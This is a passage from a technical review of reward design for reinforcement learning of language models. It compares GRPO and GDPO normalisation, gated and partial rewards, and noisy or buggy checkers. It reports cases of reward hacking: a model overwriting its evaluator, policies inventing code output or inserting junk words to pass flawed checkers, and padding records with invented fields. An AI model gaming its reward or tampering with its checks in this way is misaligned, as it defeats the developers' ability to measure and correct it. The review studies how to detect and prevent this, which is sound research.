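Normalising first favours the correct answer here only because correct answers are rarer than short ones in this group. It also misses some differences between rollouts. If two of three rollouts pass only the first rule and the third passes only the second, the two rewards are exact opposites. With equal weights, their normalised values cancel and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues give this example but claim that GDPO produces non-zero advantages.

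Normalisation can also give a secondary reward a large influence even when its coefficient is small. If all rollouts in a group earn the same main reward, the coefficient cancels, as with DeepSeek-R1's language reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested this in agents that received a small additional reward at each step. Changing the coefficient over a tenfold range left the largest advantages between about 7 and 9, and training collapsed at every setting.

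GDPO is designed to scale small rewards up to match large ones, so a developer who wants to keep a reward minor has to apply its weight after normalisation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs and advice, reports that four variants of GDPO failed to beat a baseline that put correctness first. It recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. The evidence is weak because one variant ran out of memory and another was unstable or crashed.

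### Does separate normalisation work better?

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A simpler remedy, removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, gave 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format.

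They then trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Compared with GRPO, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark and higher accuracy in 10 of them. These results favor GDPO but fall short of the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms GRPO. On AIME, all three models were less accurate after training with either method than before, so part of GDPO's advantage there was that it reduced accuracy less.

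Later papers differ on the size of the benefit. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and GDPO on programming problems with four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was nearly the same for three sizes (for example, 43.3% with GRPO and 43.4% with GDPO at 3 billion parameters), and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. The paper's own method keeps the summed reward but divides it by a quantity based on the correlations between rewards, so a reward with a large numerical range can't dominate the denominator. This method had the highest average accuracy at every size.

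*Two is better than one* (2026) provides a cleaner test because its runs differed only in the order of normalising and adding. A 1.5-billion-parameter model held its peak accuracy through training when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and then declined when they were summed first. The rewards came partly from the model's own certainty, so the result may not carry over to fixed rules. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate normalisation is still a form of weighting, because the rewards are added before the update, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

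Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that a nearly mastered rule can keep a large influence. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are short enough and four are correct, including the long one. Under GDPO, the long correct rollout gets +1 for correctness and −2.65 for length, a total of −1.65. A short wrong rollout gets −1 for correctness and +0.38 for length, a total of −0.62. The update therefore discourages the long correct rollout more strongly than a short wrong one.

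Their remedy reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. If $m_k$ is the batch average of reward $k$ as a fraction of its range, the new weight is

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1-m_k)^\gamma$$

With $\gamma = 1$, if 95% of the outputs in a batch are short enough and 50% are correct, the length reward gets a weight of 0.05 and the correctness reward a weight of 0.5. The long correct rollout then has a total reward of +0.37, and the short wrong one has −0.48.

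The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on correctness and length with several methods, using two or three training seeds for each, and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Weights that shrink with mastery | 49.9% | 856 |

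Here GDPO beat GRPO by more than nine points and produced shorter answers, but only adaptive weighting matched the untrained model's accuracy. Its 2.1-point lead over that model is no larger than the variation between seeds. Adaptive weighting isn't a constraint in the sense defined above, because it sets no minimum for the reward whose weight has shrunk. In a separate set of 15 comparisons on mathematics, it exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO in 10, although never in more than 1.7% of responses.

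### Lowering a weight or adding a gate

Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of sums and gates. To prioritize correctness over brevity in training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, they first lowered the weight of the length reward. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. The model clearly wrote more long answers on AIME only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

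They then restored the weight to 1 but paid the length reward only for correct answers. The change affects a single kind of output:

| Output | Sum | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, a group with no correct answers still teaches the policy to be brief. With the gate, such a group produces no update, so the policy can't earn anything by giving up early on a hard problem. On AIME, the results were:

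| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy with both algorithms but also led to more long responses, and only GDPO with the gate beat the starting model. Once the gate had set which goal came first, the length weight could adjust the balance. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses, as a developer would expect.

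### What partial credit buys

A gate makes success rarer, which is a problem for a policy that seldom succeeds. Partial credit makes rewards more frequent. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured its benefit on one AIME problem that asks how many integer pairs satisfy an equation. The right answer is 117, but a solver who counts the pair (0, 0) twice gets 118.

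Their reward is 1.0 for an answer of 117 and 0.6 for 118. For any other answer, a 32-billion-parameter judge model checks for five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The later steps are worth more, to keep the policy from learning only the easy ones. The program subtracts 0.3 if the output repeats itself without reaching the right answer and 0.5 if it doesn't end with a boxed answer, then sets any negative total to zero. Since the steps add up to 0.6, an output without a box scores at most 0.1, so the format penalty acts almost as a gate even though it is subtracted.

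Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2%, and training with partial credit raised it to 92.2%. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same problem, so the result shows that partial credit can lead a model to a rare solution, but not that it improves mathematical ability in general.

A second version of the model, which the researchers had first trained to avoid the right answer, reached an average reward of about 0.6 with partial credit but never answered correctly. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. However, the answer 118 earns 0.6 even without any working, so the model may just have learned to give that close but wrong answer.

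The same paper tested partial credit on text by training models to produce a 68-character film quotation. The simple reward required the full quotation, while the graded one was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation 0.5% of the time before training, 10.0% after training with the simple reward, and 48.8% with the graded one. But an output missing only the last word still scores 0.94 under the graded reward, so the policy gains little by finishing the sentence. Partial credit also can't help a model that is unable to earn it. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation before training and failed with either reward.

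### What partial credit invites

Hu and colleagues' reward for programming shows how to keep partial credit from outweighing success. It has seven terms:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Required format | 0.05 |
| Valid syntax | 0.05 |
| Compiles | 0.05 |
| Runs without errors | 0.25 |
| Passes every test | 0.60 |
| Structural similarity to a reference program | 0.30 |
| Speed, only if every test passes | 0.20 |

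A program that runs but fails the tests can earn at most 0.70, while one that passes earns at least 1.00, so partial credit can never beat a correct solution. A failing program can still score close to 0.70 because the similarity term ignores the values of constants.

A policy that rarely passes the tests will mostly learn the easier reward terms. With this reward and GRPO, the smallest model's share of programs that ran without errors rose from 61.4% to 87.7%, but the share that passed every test rose only from 1.8% to 3.1%. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they added a reward for running without errors to a reward for passing tests and a length reward. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors on the CodeContests benchmark fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the average share of tests passed hardly changed (65.8% and 65.6%). On TACO, another benchmark, errors also fell, but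 the share of tests passed dropped from 48.4% to 45.1%. In both studies, partial credit mainly improved the property it rewarded. Clay and colleagues' much larger gain came from rewarding steps that lead directly to the answer.

The developers of an on-device input method, a keyboard app that suggests text, used a more elaborate reward. Shan, Xu and Che (2026), in *HUOZIIME*, trained a small model to decide when to look up stored facts about the user and when to save new ones. All outputs earn 0.2 for a short, well-formed reasoning block, lose 0.2 if it is too long or no text follows it, and lose 0.5 for broken tags. The rest depends on the type of prompt:

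| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Continue the user's text | 1.5 minus a quality penalty; −1.5 if the model requests a memory |
| Request a memory | 2.5 for perfect format, 0.3 for partial, −1.0 for wrong; 0.5 more if the query isn't empty; 1.0 less for text outside the tags |
| Save facts as a record | 1.5 plus 0.2 per field if the record is valid; −1.0 if invalid; −1.5 for reporting nothing to save |
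| Ignore useless text | 1.5 for reporting only that there is nothing to save; 0 with extra text; −1.0 for creating a record |

GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, so the different maximums don't make one task more important than another. Within a task, though, the terms can favour the wrong output. The formula checks that a record is valid and counts its fields but doesn't check the facts, so a record with three true fields earns 2.1, while one with those three and seven invented ones earns 3.5. Similarly, any non-empty query earns the extra 0.5, even if it is irrelevant.

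In tests, the model produced valid records for 96.4% of the texts with something to save but correctly ignored only 71.3% of the useless ones. The researchers didn't compare this reward with a simpler one, so it isn't clear which terms helped. A developer could remove the incentive to invent fields by rewarding only fields that match a reference record, which would turn the bonus back into an exact-match reward.

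## Is a fixed rule hard to game?

Anyone who reads the formula for the keyboard app can see that invented fields earn reward, but a policy might not discover this in training. Developers often choose rules because they expect them to be harder to exploit than a learned reward, as DeepSeek's researchers did for reasoning tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a paper that calls exact match unhackable and an earlier survey that presents RLVR as effectively ending reward hacking, since a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

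Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The rule gives the same output the same score every time.
2. Passing the rule coincides with having the intended property.
3. Where the two come apart, the policy won't find the gap.
4. Therefore, training a policy to pass the rule produces the intended property.

Any deterministic program gives consistent scores if the policy can't alter it. Some coding agents can alter theirs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts while solving 1.2% of the problems. Consistency is also a drawback when a rule has a bug, because the rule rewards the same bad answer every time, whereas a judge that errs at random may reward it once and reject it the next time.

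Passing a rule is equivalent to having the intended property when that property is the string itself, as with a ban on commas in a data field. This equivalence fails for most of the other rules discussed so far, including a tolerance that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 and an encoder that scores a negation as more similar to the reference than a paraphrase. Even a formal proof checker such as Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the problem the developer had in mind. Whether a fixed rule is hard to game therefore depends mostly on whether the policy finds outputs that pass without having the property, which depends on whether the rule's errors are random or follow a pattern.

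### What random errors do to the learning signal

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate. A right output then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With a perfect checker, $J$ is 1. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of right ones, right answers receive an average reward of 0.86 and wrong ones 0.05, so $J$ is the difference, 0.81. The update still favours right answers, but less strongly.

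GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the figure somewhat. When half of all rollouts are right, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong rollouts shrinks from 2.00 to 1.63, about 81% of its original size. When only 5% are right, it shrinks from 4.59 to 2.82, or 62% of its original size.

In a theoretical analysis that Gupta and Joshi survey, Rad and colleagues predict that the policy learns at a rate proportional to $J$ when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. A coin flip accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so its $J$ is zero.

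### How much noise training tolerates

In some experiments, models still learned well when many rewards were wrong. In one that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a $J$ of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. When they inverted half of the rewards, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. In a study of programming tasks, the best validation reward stayed within two points of the run without noise when the rewards of up to 15% of groups were inverted.

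Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when researchers inverted the rewards for 30% of questions, although $J$ was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. In the programming study, inverting the rewards for 10% of individual rollouts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than inverting them for 15% of whole groups did.

The advantage formula may explain this difference. If all eight rollouts in a group fail and the noise inverts every reward, the rewards are still equal and the update is still zero. If the noise inverts only one reward, a wrong answer becomes the only one in the group counted as a success and gets an advantage of +2.65. When each rollout's reward has a 10% chance of inversion, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one inverted reward.

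The training setup matters too. In a third study, which used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. The KL penalty can make part of the drop permanent, because noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the policy settles closer to the starting model however long it trains.

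False positives also did more harm than false negatives in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments. With a checker whose $J$ was 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a perfect checker.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows the error rates, the training program can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with an estimate of the true one:

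$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, $J$ is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. An accepted output then gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Correct outputs average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But when $J$ is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimated rates.

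The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. It gives accepted outputs a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected outputs a weight of $\rho^- - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is zero for correct outputs and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average the update only pushes the policy away from wrong answers.

Both corrections only shift or rescale the reward, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel them. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages. This also makes the forward correction's benefit harder to explain, because its weights equal the noisy reward minus a constant, and in basic policy gradient theory subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. The benefit must come from practical details, such as not dividing by the group's standard deviation or how the weights interact with clipping.

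The researchers also tested errors that depend on format. Their simulated checker accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 45% of right answers in risky formats, such as decimals, and 5% of other right answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training without a correction, so training with this noise made the model worse even though $J$ was positive. The backward correction raised the score to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%.

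With a real rule-based checker, the gains were smaller. The researchers estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, the small rechecking model described earlier:

| Model | Untrained | Rule alone | Rule and rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
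| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with the rule alone. Rechecking without the correction lowered the average for three of the four models, whereas Xu and colleagues found that TinyV helped. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues rechecked every rejected answer, not just a sample.

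The corrections assume that an error doesn't depend on what the output contains. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that broke this assumption by using a model's own mistakes as reference answers. The forward correction failed in that experiment even when it used the true error rates.

### Planting errors in a perfect checker

Bugs in a program follow a pattern, which a policy may learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding known errors to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. A program can always compute the right answer, so they could track the oracle reward throughout training.

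They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and then tested them on 500 new problems:

| Error in the checker | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers if the output contains a certain LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
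| Rejects right answers if the output lacks that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The marker opens a displayed formula, and the models used it often. When the checker rejected outputs that contained it, both models learned to leave it out and then improved almost as much as with a perfect checker. The researchers classify all the random errors and all the pattern-based false negatives as mere delays. This understates the harm in two of OLMo's runs, which ended 9 and 13.5 points below the run with no errors.

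A more extreme checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its text. Both models then got better at arithmetic, though later than usual. False negatives of this kind leave the policy a way to earn reward with right answers, which it learns to use.

False positives did more damage. By about step 50, a checker that accepted approximate answers was passing nearly every wrong answer. Almost all rewards were then equal, so training plateaued. The Qwen result looks better than it is, because the untrained model's accuracy rises from 20.6% to 53.3% just from sampling its more likely tokens more often.

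A checker that makes fewer errors can do more harm in training. When the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, halving the tolerance, it accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided version, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

With the trigger word "Certainly", the models opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output, such as −33.054 for the sum above. Accuracy fell almost to zero, which the researchers call a collapse. The same pattern appeared in repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

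### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

Both words guarantee a reward, so the difference must come from the text that accompanies them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage rollout $i$ would get from a perfect checker. If the value is positive, rollouts with the trigger are better than average.

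In a group of eight rollouts with one right answer, a perfect checker gives the right rollout an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. If two of the wrong rollouts contain "python", the word's conditional advantage is −0.38. The flawed checker rewards those two as well as the right one, giving each +1.29. The two "python" rollouts invent the output of their code, so most of the positive reinforcement goes to a habit that produces wrong answers. If the right rollout and one wrong rollout contained "Certainly" instead, that word's conditional advantage would be +1.13, and reinforcing it would also reinforce some correct work.

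The trigger's initial frequency matters too, because GRPO can't reinforce a word that the policy never writes. The researchers trained OLMo with about 60 different three-token phrases as triggers, each of which initially appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
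| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one caused a collapse. That phrase comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over instead of answering. The rarer phrase disappeared before it could do harm, because outputs containing it were worse than average and correct answers earned reward without it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct work, and training then plateaued.

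The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training and learned as if the checker were perfect. It was more vulnerable to approximate answers. Training collapsed at every tolerance tested except the strictest, 0.0001, where it plateaued. Xin found this same tolerance in a real checker.

A trigger also has to earn the reward reliably to be exploited. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on the true reward, not on how often the trigger is rewarded. A more likely explanation is that a made-up answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, so a genuine attempt earns more once the policy is right more than half the time.

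These experiments refute the general claim that a policy won't find the gap. They also show that measuring a checker's error rate before training isn't enough to tell whether the checker is hard to game, because a policy can make a rare error common.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues chose the errors they studied, so their results don't show how often a real checker contains an error that a policy will exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that were already in MBPP, a widely used set of programming tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Of the untrained model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones.

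Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extended tests. Everything else was the same. In advance, he registered his main predictions and a margin of 1.5 points, below which he would treat the harm as small.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the extended tests. On 292 other tasks, the models trained with the extended tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of rewarded programs that were false positives barely changed, from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% late. The main patterns in the false positives also appeared in two other model families.

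Zhang then examined all 2,821 false positives from the first model. Only 47.6% were clearly wrong programs. In most of the other cases, the extended tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. A stricter rule is therefore not necessarily reliable.

The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and training added no new kinds and didn't make the existing ones noticeably more common. For the task with the most false positives, all 55 clearly wrong programs were different. The policy also didn't learn to exploit the gap because correct programs and false positives in the same group got the same advantage, so the update didn't favour either. In the groups with a rewarded program, the rewarded programs were all false positives only about 12% of the time.

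The contrast with "python" is probably due to how widely each trick applies. Writing "python" earned reward on every arithmetic problem, and the label lists that Helff and colleagues found would pass on every train puzzle. A program that mishandles one untested case of one MBPP task earns no reward on other tasks, so the policy has no general trick to learn.

Zhang's result is limited to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps, though a continuation to 800 steps also showed no growth. Training with either set of tests improved accuracy on the held-out MBPP tasks by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so there was little benefit for the leaky tests to remove. A larger model might find a trick that works across tasks, such as recognising the tests and hard-coding their answers.

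### Gains from random rewards

When accuracy rises during training, the rule may not be the cause. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. A random reward has a $J$ of zero, so it contains no information about which answers are right. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

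The researchers who reported the gains attribute them to GRPO's clipping rule. With a limit of 20% per update, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that this allows larger absolute increases for tokens that are already likely. Random updates could therefore strengthen the policy's existing habits. One such habit in Qwen's mathematical models is reasoning in code, which tends to lead them to right answers.

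*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark without contamination, only correct rewards led to consistent gains.

The third explanation is that strong models from any family can benefit from random rewards. Its proponents calculate that the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal, and they report gains on models other than Qwen. But another group, cited in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards don't reliably help and can do harm.

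Contamination is the most natural explanation for why the gains disappear on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. But it doesn't explain how meaningless rewards move the weights in a useful direction. Clipping could do that by making memorised answers even more likely. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question remains open.

Whatever the explanation, an improvement on an old benchmark with a Qwen model is weak evidence that the reward measured the right thing. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A control run with random rewards, like the one in *BLEUBERI*, separates the effect of the rule from the effect of training itself. It also helps to test a second model family and to use a benchmark newer than the model.

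### Fuzzing the rule before training

Fuzzing, a software testing method, feeds a program many odd inputs to find ones it mishandles. A developer can fuzz a reward function in minutes. For example, the checker for the pen question gives full reward to the bare text "32", although the prompt requires "Answer:" before the number. This happens because Python's `split` function returns the whole text when the marker is missing.

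Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built a fuzzer for three kinds of checker. It generates outputs with a known verdict, such as a text with two contradictory answers, and looks for cases that a lenient checker accepts and a strict one rejects. Ray then repaired each lenient checker step by step and measured the share of wrong outputs it still accepted:

| Checker | Before repair | Most effective repair | After all repairs |
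|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | 83% | Requiring a final-answer marker: down to 23% | 0% |
| Calls to software tools | 87% | Checking the values, not just the names of the fields: from 75% to 37% | 0% |
| Programs | 55% | Ignoring printed text and checking returned values: down to 26% | 0% |

The zeros apply only to the outputs the fuzzer generated. Ray wrote the buggy checkers deliberately, so the starting figures don't show how common such bugs are. In a more informative test of existing software, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which mentioned the right value in prose without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker based on SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the outputs, compared with 90% for Math-Verify.

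A third program, jsonschema, also accepted no wrong outputs, but it failed to parse any of them. A false-positive rate of zero is therefore meaningless unless the developer also knows how many outputs the checker could parse and how many correct ones it accepted.

Ray used a simple search program instead of training a language model. The program repeatedly chose among ready-made answer templates according to their reward. With the buggy mathematical checker as the reward, its average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of its answers passed the strict checker. With the strict checker as the reward, both figures were 76%. The templates already included exploits, so the experiment shows what happens once a policy can produce an exploit, but not how likely a policy is to produce one.

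Sampling from the policy fills that gap. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The result predicted which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks removes about half of the false positives. Sampling can also reveal which habits a flawed rule would reinforce, because it shows how often a trigger appears and how good the accompanying answers are.

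### Tracking an oracle reward

No audit before training can anticipate everything the policy will write later. During training, a developer can have a more reliable judge, such as a person or a much stronger checker, score a sample of outputs, then plot these scores beside the training reward. Such a comparison exposed the failure in Huang and colleagues' run, where the policy learned to submit a single brace.

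The training reward alone can't reveal such a failure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two tasks that use the same checker. In one task, every accepted answer is right, while in the other, some accepted answers are wrong. The checker returns the same rewards in both, so the policy gets the same updates and the logs are identical. No monitoring program that reads only those logs can tell the two tasks apart, however detailed the logs are.

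They also trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, so it could already produce the exploit. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were right.

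A developer needs few oracle labels to notice a failure on that scale. If 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs contain no errors, the true error rate among accepted outputs is below 3% with 95% confidence. The sample has to be recent, because the error rate can rise quickly once the policy finds an exploit.

Oracle scores can also guide training. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with the perfect one every tenth step, most of the runs that had plateaued improved after a delay instead. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect checker every second step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

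Moya and colleagues used the labels more directly. Their method audits accepted answers and adjusts each update to make the known errors less likely, while aiming to leave the growth in total acceptance unchanged. Because the share of accepted answers keeps rising while the errors become rarer, the share of correct answers must grow. Accuracy reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when only a quarter were. The task had one obvious exploit, which even a small sample of audits would catch repeatedly. Where errors are as varied as Zhang's wrong programs, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers might miss many kinds of error.
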